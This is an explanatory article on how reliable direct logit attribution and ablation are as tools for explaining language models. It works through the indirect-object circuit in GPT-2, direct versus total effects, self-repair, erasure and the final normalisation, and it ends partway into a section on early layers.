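# How reliable are logit attribution and ablation for explaining language models?

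## What the two methods measure

Direct logit attribution and ablation are two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Researchers use both to find out how much one part of a language model contributes to the next word the model predicts. In direct logit attribution, they treat the part's output as a set of scores for possible next words and read off the scores. In ablation, they remove the part's output and measure how much the prediction changes. Either measurement can be evidence that the part has a particular role, such as copying names or making wrong answers less likely, and many published explanations of model behaviour are chains of such roles.

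### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most interpretability work now follows the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

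A transformer first uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at every token position. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each typically containing a set of attention heads followed by an MLP.

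Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each one before it, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" the tokens that receive large weights. One set of learned numbers determines how much weight each token receives and another determines what the head copies from it, so researchers can study the two separately.

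An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It passes the vector through many simple nonlinear units called neurons and adds the result back at the same position. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in its family, has 117 million learned numbers in 12 layers, each with one MLP layer and 12 heads, for a total of 144 heads.

Everything that follows depends on the fact that heads and MLP layers only ever add to the residual stream. A later component can cancel an earlier one by adding its negative, but no component overwrites the vector. At the end of the run the residual stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

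final vector = starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model turns this vector into a prediction in three steps. First, the final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by a measure of their spread, then applies learned weights. Next, the model uses the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the normalised vector with each token's unembedding vector (the sum of the products of matching entries) to get that token's score, or logit. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

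### Direct logit attribution

Since the final vector is a sum and the dot product is linear, a logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Only the normalisation stands in the way, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. The usual remedy is to record the divisor from the actual run and hold it at that value. The other parts of the normalisation are linear, and one can fold them into the unembedding. Write *c* for a component's output, u(*t*) for the unembedding vector of token *t*, and *s* for the recorded divisor. The component's direct logit attribution (DLA) for that token is then

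DLA(*c*, *t*) = u(*t*) · *c* / *s*

A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The unembedding vector is (1.5, 0.5) for "Mary" and (0.5, 1.0) for "John". At the last position, one head adds (2, 1) to the residual stream and the rest of the model adds a total of (1, 3), so the final vector is (3, 4). The model normalises this vector by dividing it by its length, which is 5.

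The head's score for "Mary" is (1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) / 5 = 0.7, and its score for "John" is (0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1) / 5 = 0.4. The head raises both names, but it raises the right one more. More directly, the dot product of the head's output with the difference between the two unembedding vectors, (1.0, −0.5), divided by 5, is (1.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / 5 = 0.3. The rest of the model contributes (1.0 × 1 − 0.5 × 3) / 5 = −0.1. The two contributions add up to 0.2, which is the lead that "Mary" has over "John" in the model's output. By this measure, the model gets the answer right because the head's contribution outweighs that of the rest of the model, which favors "John".

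Some published scores omit the divisor. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) defines logit attribution as the bare dot product, arguing that the normalisation is approximately linear. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) also uses the bare dot product. It acknowledges that its scores lack the proper scale, and reports that approximate corrections left its correlations much the same. Omitting the divisor does not change the ranking of heads within one prompt, because they all share it, but the sizes of scores from different papers cannot be reliably compared.

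### Why researchers subtract two logits

The 0.3 in the example is a contribution to a logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate token minus that of another. Researchers usually prefer this difference to a single logit, which means little by itself because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 1.2 times as probable.

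Subtraction also removes any effect that a component has equally on both candidates. For example, in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on Sudoku solutions, with each token placing one digit in one cell. In the last MLP layer they found 91 neurons that each become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Their DLA of the output weights shows that such a neuron, when active, adds 3.00 logits on average to the tokens for its cell, and that the boost is almost identical for all nine digits (standard deviation 0.10). The neuron's score is therefore close to zero when the correct digit is compared with the other eight for that cell, although anyone who looked only at the correct digit's logit would conclude that the neuron picks the digit. Earlier parts of the model pick it, since the correct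 digit already ranks first for its cell in 98.77% of cases before the last MLP layer acts.

The neuron still matters because it determines which cell the model fills next. On boards where two cells were ready, Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the neuron for the cell that the model was about to fill, and the probability of the correct token fell by 0.59. A logit difference between the two cells would have shown this effect, unlike one between two digits in the same cell. A DLA score therefore always depends on which pair of tokens the researcher chose. García-Carrasco and colleagues studied the completion of three-letter acronyms, where every other capital letter is a possible error, so they compared the correct letter with the wrong letter that had the highest logit.

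### Ablation

An ablation compares two runs of the model on the same text. The first is an ordinary run. In the second, the researcher replaces one component's output with something that lacks the information the component had computed, so every later component works from the altered residual stream. The score is the change in the model's output, measured as a logit, a logit difference, a probability or an error rate.

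*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) states the simplest version as a formula. Its test sequences contain three random tokens A, B and C, then a gap, then A and B again, and the model should continue with C. For a head *h*,

ablation score(*h*) = logit of C in the normal run − logit of C with *h* set to zero

A positive score means that the head promoted the token. Some authors, including Kniazev and Fijalkow, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive score in their work means that the component suppressed the token.

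Four replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zeros.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component gave on a different text.
- Optimal ablation substitutes the one constant vector that hurts the model's performance least.

The four kinds of ablation can give different results for the same head. Wang and colleagues, for example, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. In all four, later components can respond to the change, so ablation measures the head's total effect, while direct logit attribution (DLA) measures only its direct effect. Wendler (2024) shows this distinction in *Direct logit attribution* by writing the logits as the unembedding applied to the head's output plus the unembedding applied to everything later components compute.

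### Where the methods came from

DLA grew out of the "logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in the August 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. The method takes a vector from the middle of GPT-2, applies the unembedding to it as if the model had already finished, and looks at the top-ranked tokens. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of the right kind. The top tokens then converged on the final prediction, often well before the last layer.

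The logit lens is applied to the whole residual stream at a given depth. Elhage and colleagues argued that the stream is not fundamental because it is only a sum, and that one should multiply out each part's contribution. They showed this "logit effect" for single heads in small models without MLP layers. A year later, Wang and colleagues used the same dot product, as a "logit score", on heads in GPT-2 small. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, credit all three works with the technique and point out that the technique assumes that what a component writes to the residual stream stays there.

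Ablation has no such clear starting point. Engineers who prune networks also delete parts of a trained model and check what it can still do, but their aim is to make the model smaller. Wang and colleagues cite *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) as earlier work on heads with redundant functions. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described ablation (multiplying the activation by zero) as ordinary practice.

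### The indirect object task and its heads

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues designed to trace one complete behaviour through a real language model. The first clause introduces two names, the second repeats one of them as its subject, and the model should finish with the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

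A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together carry out roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven roles. In the usual notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from zero.

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | record that the token before was "John" |
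| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | produce the same signal from the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
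| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | take over the name movers' work when those heads are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John". Induction heads also occur well outside this task. Elhage and colleagues had described them in small models as heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This lets a model continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and it requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the IOI task, the model instead uses the induction heads' output to locate where the repeated name first appeared.

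Wang and colleagues gathered several kinds of evidence for the name movers. They first used path patching, which replaces a component's output along selected routes only, to look for heads that directly influence the logits. They then found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name, as measured by the logit score (correlation above 0.81). They also passed names directly through the heads' copying weights. For each of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

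Wang and colleagues used ablation to check the 26 heads together. When they kept these heads at the positions where they had a role and mean-ablated all other attention heads, the model retained 87% of its original logit difference. They computed the averages from texts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replacement preserved the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it was.

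The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token and the model fails often enough for its failures to be worth studying. The model's accuracy was 79.7%, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures probably measure different things, since it is easier for "Mary" to outrank "John" than to outrank every other token in the vocabulary.

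### How researchers use them now

Work from 2026 often uses DLA to suggest a component's role and ablation to test it. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow used DLA on the Sudoku model and found that certain heads each lower the logits of digits already present in one region of the board. They then mean-ablated three of these heads, one at a time. The logits of illegal placements in the ablated head's region rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while those in a comparable region fell slightly.

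The practice extends to much larger models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions that go wrong at a single plus or minus sign, in five open models with between 14 and 72 billion parameters. For every MLP layer, they computed the DLA for the sign the model wrote minus the DLA for the other sign. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B, which they call an amplifier, pushed towards whichever sign the model was writing. Layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B, which they call a stamp, pushed towards a minus even in solutions where the model correctly wrote a plus. They then ablated single layers, groups of layers and individual heads, with randomly chosen sets as a control.

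DLA has also begun to replace an older method that identifies heads by where they attend. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by their direct contribution to the answer's logit. It argues that attention patterns are enough to find heads that copy a passage word for word, but miss heads that transform what they retrieve.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) pairs the two methods most systematically, in a study of heads that help a model pick up a rule from examples in its prompt. Wang screened the heads of three small Pythia models by DLA, then assigned roles by intervening on each head's direct path to the output. "Writers" support the answer that follows the rule, and "cancellers" oppose it. Ablation on 500 new prompts supported these labels in all six combinations of model and task. Zeroing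 the cancellers raised the correct answer's lead by 0.13 to 0.29, in the same units as a logit difference, and zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99.

In one of the six combinations, the smallest model on one of the two tasks, removing the writers lowered performance by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both together changed almost nothing. A researcher who had ablated the fourteen heads only as a group would have judged them irrelevant to the task.

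The two methods also disagree about heads in the IOI circuit, in both directions. A previous-token head does its work at an early position in the sentence, where its output can't directly affect the final prediction, so DLA doesn't count it. Yet the logit difference falls when Wang and colleagues disrupt what the head passes on to the induction heads. Conversely, the three name movers have the strongest direct effect in favor of "Mary" of any heads in the model, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

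## Why the two scores can differ

In the IOI circuit, DLA misses the previous-token heads, and ablation makes the name movers look almost unnecessary. The two methods measure different quantities, so neither result is a measurement error. Some short algebra shows that the difference comes from how later components respond, how the final normalisation changes, and any score that the replacement output has of its own.

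### Direct, indirect and total effects

The terms come from the statistical study of cause and effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's direct effect therefore raises the risk, while its indirect effect, through fewer pregnancies, lowers it. A trial that only counts thromboses measures the total effect. Even if that total were near zero, the pill could still harm a woman who could not become pregnant anyway, because she would get only the direct effect.

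*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to language models, where a researcher can set any internal value and rerun the model. Suppose a component normally outputs *c*, and the researcher replaces that output with *c̃*.

- The total effect is the change in the logit when every later component recomputes its output from the altered residual stream.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the normal run.
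- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its normal output *c*, but the later components take the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

An ablation measures the total effect by construction. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects must add up to the total in linear systems but need not in nonlinear ones. A transformer is far from linear, but its last step is a sum of component outputs divided by a single number. If that divisor stays fixed, the change in the logit is the change in the component's own term plus the changes in the later components' terms. The direct and indirect effects then add up exactly, even if the later components are nonlinear.

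### Why DLA is a direct effect

The derivation by McGrath and colleagues takes three steps. Let *r* be the sum of everything else in the residual stream at the final position, *u* the unembedding vector of the token, and *s* the divisor from the normal run. The logit in the normal run is

*u* · (*c* + *r*) / *s*

For the direct effect, the researcher swaps in *c̃* and leaves *r* and *s* as they were:

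*u* · (*c̃* + *r*) / *s*

Subtracting the first line from the second removes *r*:

direct effect = *u* · (*c̃* − *c*) / *s* = DLA(*c̃*) − DLA(*c*)

In a zero ablation, *c̃* is the zero vector and its DLA is zero, so the direct effect is −DLA(*c*). A head with a DLA of 0.5 directly lowers the logit by 0.5 when it disappears. (McGrath and colleagues equate the two quantities without the minus sign, although their own equations imply it.)

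With any other replacement, the term DLA(*c̃*) remains. McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs with ones from other prompts. They consider the term negligible if the prompts are well chosen, because otherwise the "ablated" component would still be promoting the token. In a mean ablation, the term can be as large as the component's DLA. If a head adds 0.4 to the logit of "the" on every text, its DLA is 0.4, but its average output adds the same 0.4, so mean ablation has no direct effect on that logit. DLA always measures a component's output relative to zero, whichever replacement the ablation uses.

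### Work at earlier positions

The model computes the logits after the final "to" from the residual stream at "to" alone, and only attention heads move information between positions. Anything a component writes at an earlier token must therefore pass through at least one later head to reach the prediction. The direct effect is calculated with that later head held fixed. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the same position as the prediction can therefore have a direct effect. Components at earlier positions have a direct effect of exactly zero, even if the model depends on them heavily.

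In the IOI circuit, nine of the 26 heads (the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) make their contribution earlier in the sentence. Every head runs at every position, so these heads also write something at the last word, "to". DLA scores that output, but the score does not measure what the head contributed earlier. Ablation also misses the earlier contribution if the researcher replaces the head's output only at the last position, so a reported ablation score is hard to interpret without the list of ablated positions.

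DLA can miss a head's effect even when the head writes at the position DLA measures. The S-inhibition heads write at "to", but they contribute by changing where the name movers attend. Their contribution reaches the logits through the name movers' output, so DLA attributes it to the name movers. In general, DLA assigns the whole of a logit to the last component in each chain.

### Erasure and self-repair

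A component can also have a large direct effect and no total effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which an input *u* sets the output of one component, *x* = *u*, and a second component *f* can respond to both:

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

They ask which functions *f* would leave *y* unchanged when a researcher sets *x* to zero. One answer is erasure, *f* = −*x*, where the second component always cancels the first. Another is self-repair, where *f* is 0 when *x* has its normal value *u*, and *u* otherwise. With *u* = 2, the two versions behave as follows.

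| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | *x* = 2, *f* = −2, *y* = 0 | *x* = 2, *f* = 0, *y* = 2 |
| *x* set to 0, *f* responds | *f* = 0, *y* = 0 | *f* = 2, *y* = 2 |
| *x* set to 0, *f* held at its normal value | *f* = −2, *y* = −2 | *f* = 0, *y* = 0 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect | −2 | −2 |

The total effect is zero in both versions. Under erasure, nothing that *x* writes reaches the output, so *x* plays no part in the intact model's answer. Under self-repair, *x* produces the entire answer in the intact model, and the second component would produce it only if *x* failed. A researcher who relied on ablation would dismiss *x* in both cases, which is wrong under self-repair. One who relied on DLA would wrongly credit *x* with the answer under erasure.

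Using both methods on *x* does not distinguish erasure from self-repair, because the table has the same pair of scores for each. The second component also responds to the ablation in the same way, with *f* rising by 2 in both cases. But its DLA in the normal run is −2 under erasure and 0 under self-repair, so the researcher has to score the second component before the ablation as well as after it.

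Erasure is usually partial. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), one component adds *x* to a logit, and a later component reads this and adds −0.7*x*. DLA gives the first component a score of *x*, but zero ablation removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda count this as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component causes both contributions, the later component still adds −0.7*x* after the ablation, so the logit falls by the full *x* and the two methods agree.

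Real components may not repair themselves like the switch in the toy version. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that an ordinary ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a steady opposing force, because it tests only one altered value of *x*. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually in four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, that were judging statements true or false. In each model, they set one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict to a series of values between "true" and "false", and measured the contributions of later neurons and similar small units.

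Of the 81 later units that the change could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to it, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted those at two other settings with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is much closer to *f* = −*x* than to a switch. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The two other settings also lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit just as well.

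### The final normalisation

So far the divisor *s* has stayed fixed, but in a real ablation it changes with the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda work out the consequence for a head with no later components to respond to it. Write *L* for the old logit, *s* and *s′* for the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. The sum in the residual stream changes by the head's share and the model divides the result by *s′*, so the new logit is

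(*s* / *s′*) × (*L* + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (*s* / *s′* − 1) × *L* + (*s* / *s′*) × ΔDE

The first term rescales everything the model had already computed. It can be large because *L* is typically much larger than any one head's contribution. For example, suppose the old logit is 10 and the ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 0.5 to zero, so that ΔDE = −0.5.

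| *s* / *s′* | Rescaling of the old logit | Rescaled direct effect | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 |

When the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the ablation appears to show that the model compensated for 38% of the head's lost contribution. The sign flips once the ratio of the old divisor to the new one exceeds 10 / 9.5, or about 1.053. At a ratio of 1.06, the ablation suggests that the head was lowering the right answer's logit. The change in the divisor alone produces both results, since no later component has done anything in these examples.

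The ratio usually exceeds one because removing *c* shortens the residual stream unless the rest of the stream points quite strongly against *c*. Even a head whose output is at right angles to everything else adds some length, which is lost when the head is removed. Components that promote the same token tend to point the same way, so removing one shortens the stream more. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of a small Pythia model on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, and found a ratio above one in every zero ablation and in 90.66% of resample ablations.

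When an ablation shortens the residual stream, the lead can fall by either less or more than DLA predicts. For a zero ablation, *L* + ΔDE is the contribution of the rest of the model, and the smaller divisor amplifies it whether it is positive or negative. In the two-dimensional example with Mary and John, the head contributed 0.3 to a lead of 0.2, and the rest of the model contributed −0.1, in favor of "John". Without the head, the residual stream is (1, 3), with a length of about 3.16 instead of 5, and the lead becomes −0.5 / 3.16, or −0.16. The lead has fallen by 0.36, more than the 0.3 that DLA predicts, because the normalisation amplified the negative contribution from the rest of the model.

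The same example shows why direct and indirect effects don't sum to the total effect when the divisor can change. Removing the head under the old divisor changes the lead by −0.30, and keeping the head but applying the new divisor changes it by +0.12. These sum to −0.18, but doing both at once changes the lead by −0.36. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call such a difference an interaction in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, and prove that it is zero when the model downstream is affine (linear apart from a constant). Their terms differ from those of McGrath and colleagues. They treat the change of prompt as the cause and the component as an intermediate step, so they call the result of patching one component an indirect effect.

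Some researchers count the change in the divisor as part of the direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtract the component from the final residual stream and recompute the normalisation. By that standard, DLA was off by an average of 49% of the typical size of the direct effect across the heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model with fixed numbers in place of all the divisors, and the discrepancy fell to zero, as it must when the divisors are fixed. They compared only the correct token's logit, so some of the 49% may be a shift common to all tokens, which would not change any prediction.

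Baroni and colleagues also examined neurons that matter only because of the normalisation. Three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium have large output weights but push all logits about equally, so they have almost no DLA for one token over another. They lengthen the residual stream, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model's predictions less confident. Mean-ablating each neuron worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in the version with fixed divisors. DLA therefore misses these neurons' effect even in the last layer, where one might expect it to be most reliable.

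A researcher can remove the normalisation term by reusing the divisors from the normal run during the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for every normalisation step in GPT-2 small, to check whether the backup heads in the IOI circuit were an artefact of normalisation. If they were, they should have become harder to detect. Instead, the chance that the method ranked a known backup head above another head rose from 94% to 98%. Ahmad and colleagues likewise attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation. However, they moved neurons towards the value for the opposite answer, which need not shorten the residual stream as a deletion does. Normalisation can therefore produce effects that look like self-repair, but it doesn't explain all of the self-repair observed.

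### Centred logits and pairs of tokens

The normalisation formula contains the old logit, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that a raw logit has no natural zero. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector would not change any prediction. But if this raised the old logit in the example from 10 to 110, the rescaling term at a ratio of 1.02 would grow from 0.2 to 2.2, and the apparent self-repair would grow with it.

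There are two ways to avoid this. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, centre the logits by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary, so each logit becomes a comparison with the average token. The alternative is to compare two tokens *a* and *b*, in which case the rescaling term becomes

(*s* / *s′* − 1) × (*L*ₐ − *L*ᵦ)

Rushing and Nanda note that two logits can easily differ by 10, so a ratio of 1.02 can shift their difference by 0.2. The average logit difference in the IOI task was 3.56, which the same ratio shifts by only 0.07. Studies that use logit differences between close competitors are therefore less affected by the problem than studies that follow one confident prediction.

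Centred logits and logit differences can still give different answers. If a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 3 each and changes no others, the difference between the two names stays the same, but the centred logit of "Mary" rises by almost 3, because centring subtracts only the average change across the whole vocabulary. Researchers comparing DLA with ablation therefore have to use the same convention for both.

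### When the scores must agree

Adding the later components to the normalisation formula gives the full relation between the two methods. Let *R* be the sum of all changes in the later components' direct effects, again measured with the old divisor. Then

change in logit = (*s* / *s′* − 1) × *L* + (*s* / *s′*) × (DLA(*c̃*) − DLA(*c*) + *R*)

The drop in the logit is guaranteed to equal DLA(*c*) under these conditions:

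- The later components' changes add up to zero for the measured token or pair (*R* = 0).
- The divisor stays the same, or the researcher holds it fixed (*s* = *s′*).
- The replacement has no score of its own (DLA(*c̃*) = 0).

If any of these fails, the scores can still coincide, but only because the remaining terms happen to cancel.

The architecture guarantees the first condition for only a few components. In GPT-2, the last layer's heads feed into its MLP, so only that MLP has no later component. The Pythia models run each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so the last layer's heads have no later component either. Rushing and Nanda used such heads to isolate the effect of normalisation, since no other component could have responded. Everywhere else, *R* depends on how later components respond to the altered residual stream. If the ablated component promoted the token, *R* is positive when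 later components compensate for its loss and negative when they relied on it and now do worse. In most layers of the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablation did less damage than DLA predicted. They had expected the negative case to dominate, which would have made the damage at least as large as predicted.

*R* can also be zero if one later component compensates, another breaks down, and their changes cancel. Agreement between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that the ablation left the rest of the model unchanged. To check, a researcher has to record each later component's direct effect with and without the ablation.

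The formula also applies to groups of components. A group's DLA score is the sum of its members' scores, but the effect of ablating the whole group may differ from the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone, particularly when some members are redundant or depend on one another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses summed scores to choose sets of heads, but doesn't treat the sums as predictions of the effect of intervening on a whole set in one run.

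## Cases in which direct logit attribution misleads

A DLA score correctly measures a component's direct effect relative to zero, but researchers can easily read more into it. They may credit a head with changing a logit when later components cancel the change, or dismiss an early head because its output doesn't yet point towards any useful token.

### A head whose output later heads erase

Janiak and colleagues found a case of cancellation in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 entries. They were testing a conjecture by Elhage and colleagues. A model's heads and neurons produce far more numbers than the residual stream has entries, so some components might free up space by removing what earlier ones wrote.

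To measure how much of a component's output survives, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio. For a component's output **b** and any other vector **a**,

PR(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / |**b**|²

where |**b**|² is the dot product of **b** with itself. The ratio is 1 if **a** contains all of **b**, 0 if the two are at right angles, and negative if **a** points against **b**. For example, if one head writes (2, 1) and a later head writes (−1.8, −0.9), the later head's ratio is −4.5 / 5 = −0.9, so it removes 90% of the first head's output. The ratio for the whole residual stream is the sum of the ratios for everything in it, which lets a researcher trace a fall to the components that caused it.

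They ran 300 random samples of training text through the model and tracked every component this way. The most striking case was L0H2, head 2 of layer 0. The stream's ratio rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer together removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output by writing in the opposite direction. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so these heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

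A negative ratio doesn't prove that the six heads respond to L0H2, because they might write the same vector anyway. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the information that the layer-2 heads copy, without changing the heads' attention weights or the rest of the model. Cutting this path brought the median ratio for each erasing head close to zero and raised the stream's ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, which suggests that later components also contribute to the erasure.

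They then checked how the erasure affects DLA. On 30 samples of training text, they used DLA to measure L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. They did the same for the erasing heads, but counted only the part of their output that disappears when L0H2's output is missing. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so for every 1.0 that L0H2 appeared to add to a logit difference, the erasing heads took away about 0.61 on average.

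The slope is well below the 91% that the projection ratio gives. One likely reason is that the erasing heads don't write an exact negative of L0H2's output, and the parts that don't cancel also affect the logits. Given this slope, about 39% of L0H2's score survives layer 2's attention on average. The scores are too high, but this experiment doesn't show that they are entirely false.

### The four prompts

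To show this more clearly, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the same direction as L0H2's output. They chose four and, for each one, wrote a prompt for which the model's top prediction is that token.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
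| A Python class definition ending in "def" | `__` | "get" | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

DLA gives L0H2 a substantial positive score on all four prompts. If the head used the cupboard sentence to predict "bottom", its score should fall when its input no longer includes that sentence. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and the score barely changed. When they did the same to four other heads with high scores on these prompts, those heads' scores changed sharply. They conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions.

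This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a head that adds 0.5 to "bottom" relative to "top" on every prompt has a direct effect of 0.5 by the usual definition. The replacement test shows only that the contribution carries no information about the prompt. A head with a constant output that nothing erases would give the same result, so the evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the cut path. The test also compares DLA scores with each other, so it doesn't measure how far the model's actual lead for "bottom" would fall without L0H2.

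Subtracting the head's average output would probably have removed the false scores on these prompts, because a head that writes the same vector on every text would then score zero, as it does under mean ablation. Janiak and colleagues did not try this. Their replacement texts had the same number of tokens as the prompts, so the result shows only that L0H2's output is stable at a given position. The output might still vary between positions, so a researcher would need a separate average for each one.

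The subtraction wouldn't account for erasure in general. Suppose an early head records which name occurs twice, a middle layer uses that record, and a later head deletes it. The record differs from prompt to prompt, so the subtraction doesn't remove it and it still gets a DLA score, although none of it reaches the output. Detecting the erasure requires looking at the later components, for example with the projection ratio.

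Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining DLA with activation patching. Varying the correct answer works well when a head promotes the same token regardless of the prompt. Suppose the correct answer is "bottom" rather than "top" in half the prompts, and the reverse in the other half. A head that always raises the logit of "bottom" by 0.5 relative to "top" scores +0.5 on the first half and −0.5 on the second, for an average of zero.

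The example proves that DLA can give a high score to a head whose output later heads mostly remove. It can't show how often this happens, because it covers only one head that stood out in one small model and four tokens chosen to match that head's output. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge this limit. McGrath and colleagues report erasure by MLP layers in a much larger model, so erasure is not confined to GELU-4L.

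### Early layers and the unembedding

DLA can also underrate a component when no later component erases its output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in coordinates. A layer can store a concept along any direction that later layers can use, and only the last layers have to use the directions that the unembedding reads. An early head may therefore write the right answer in a form that the unembedding would map to noise, and later layers may translate it into the directions that the unembedding reads.

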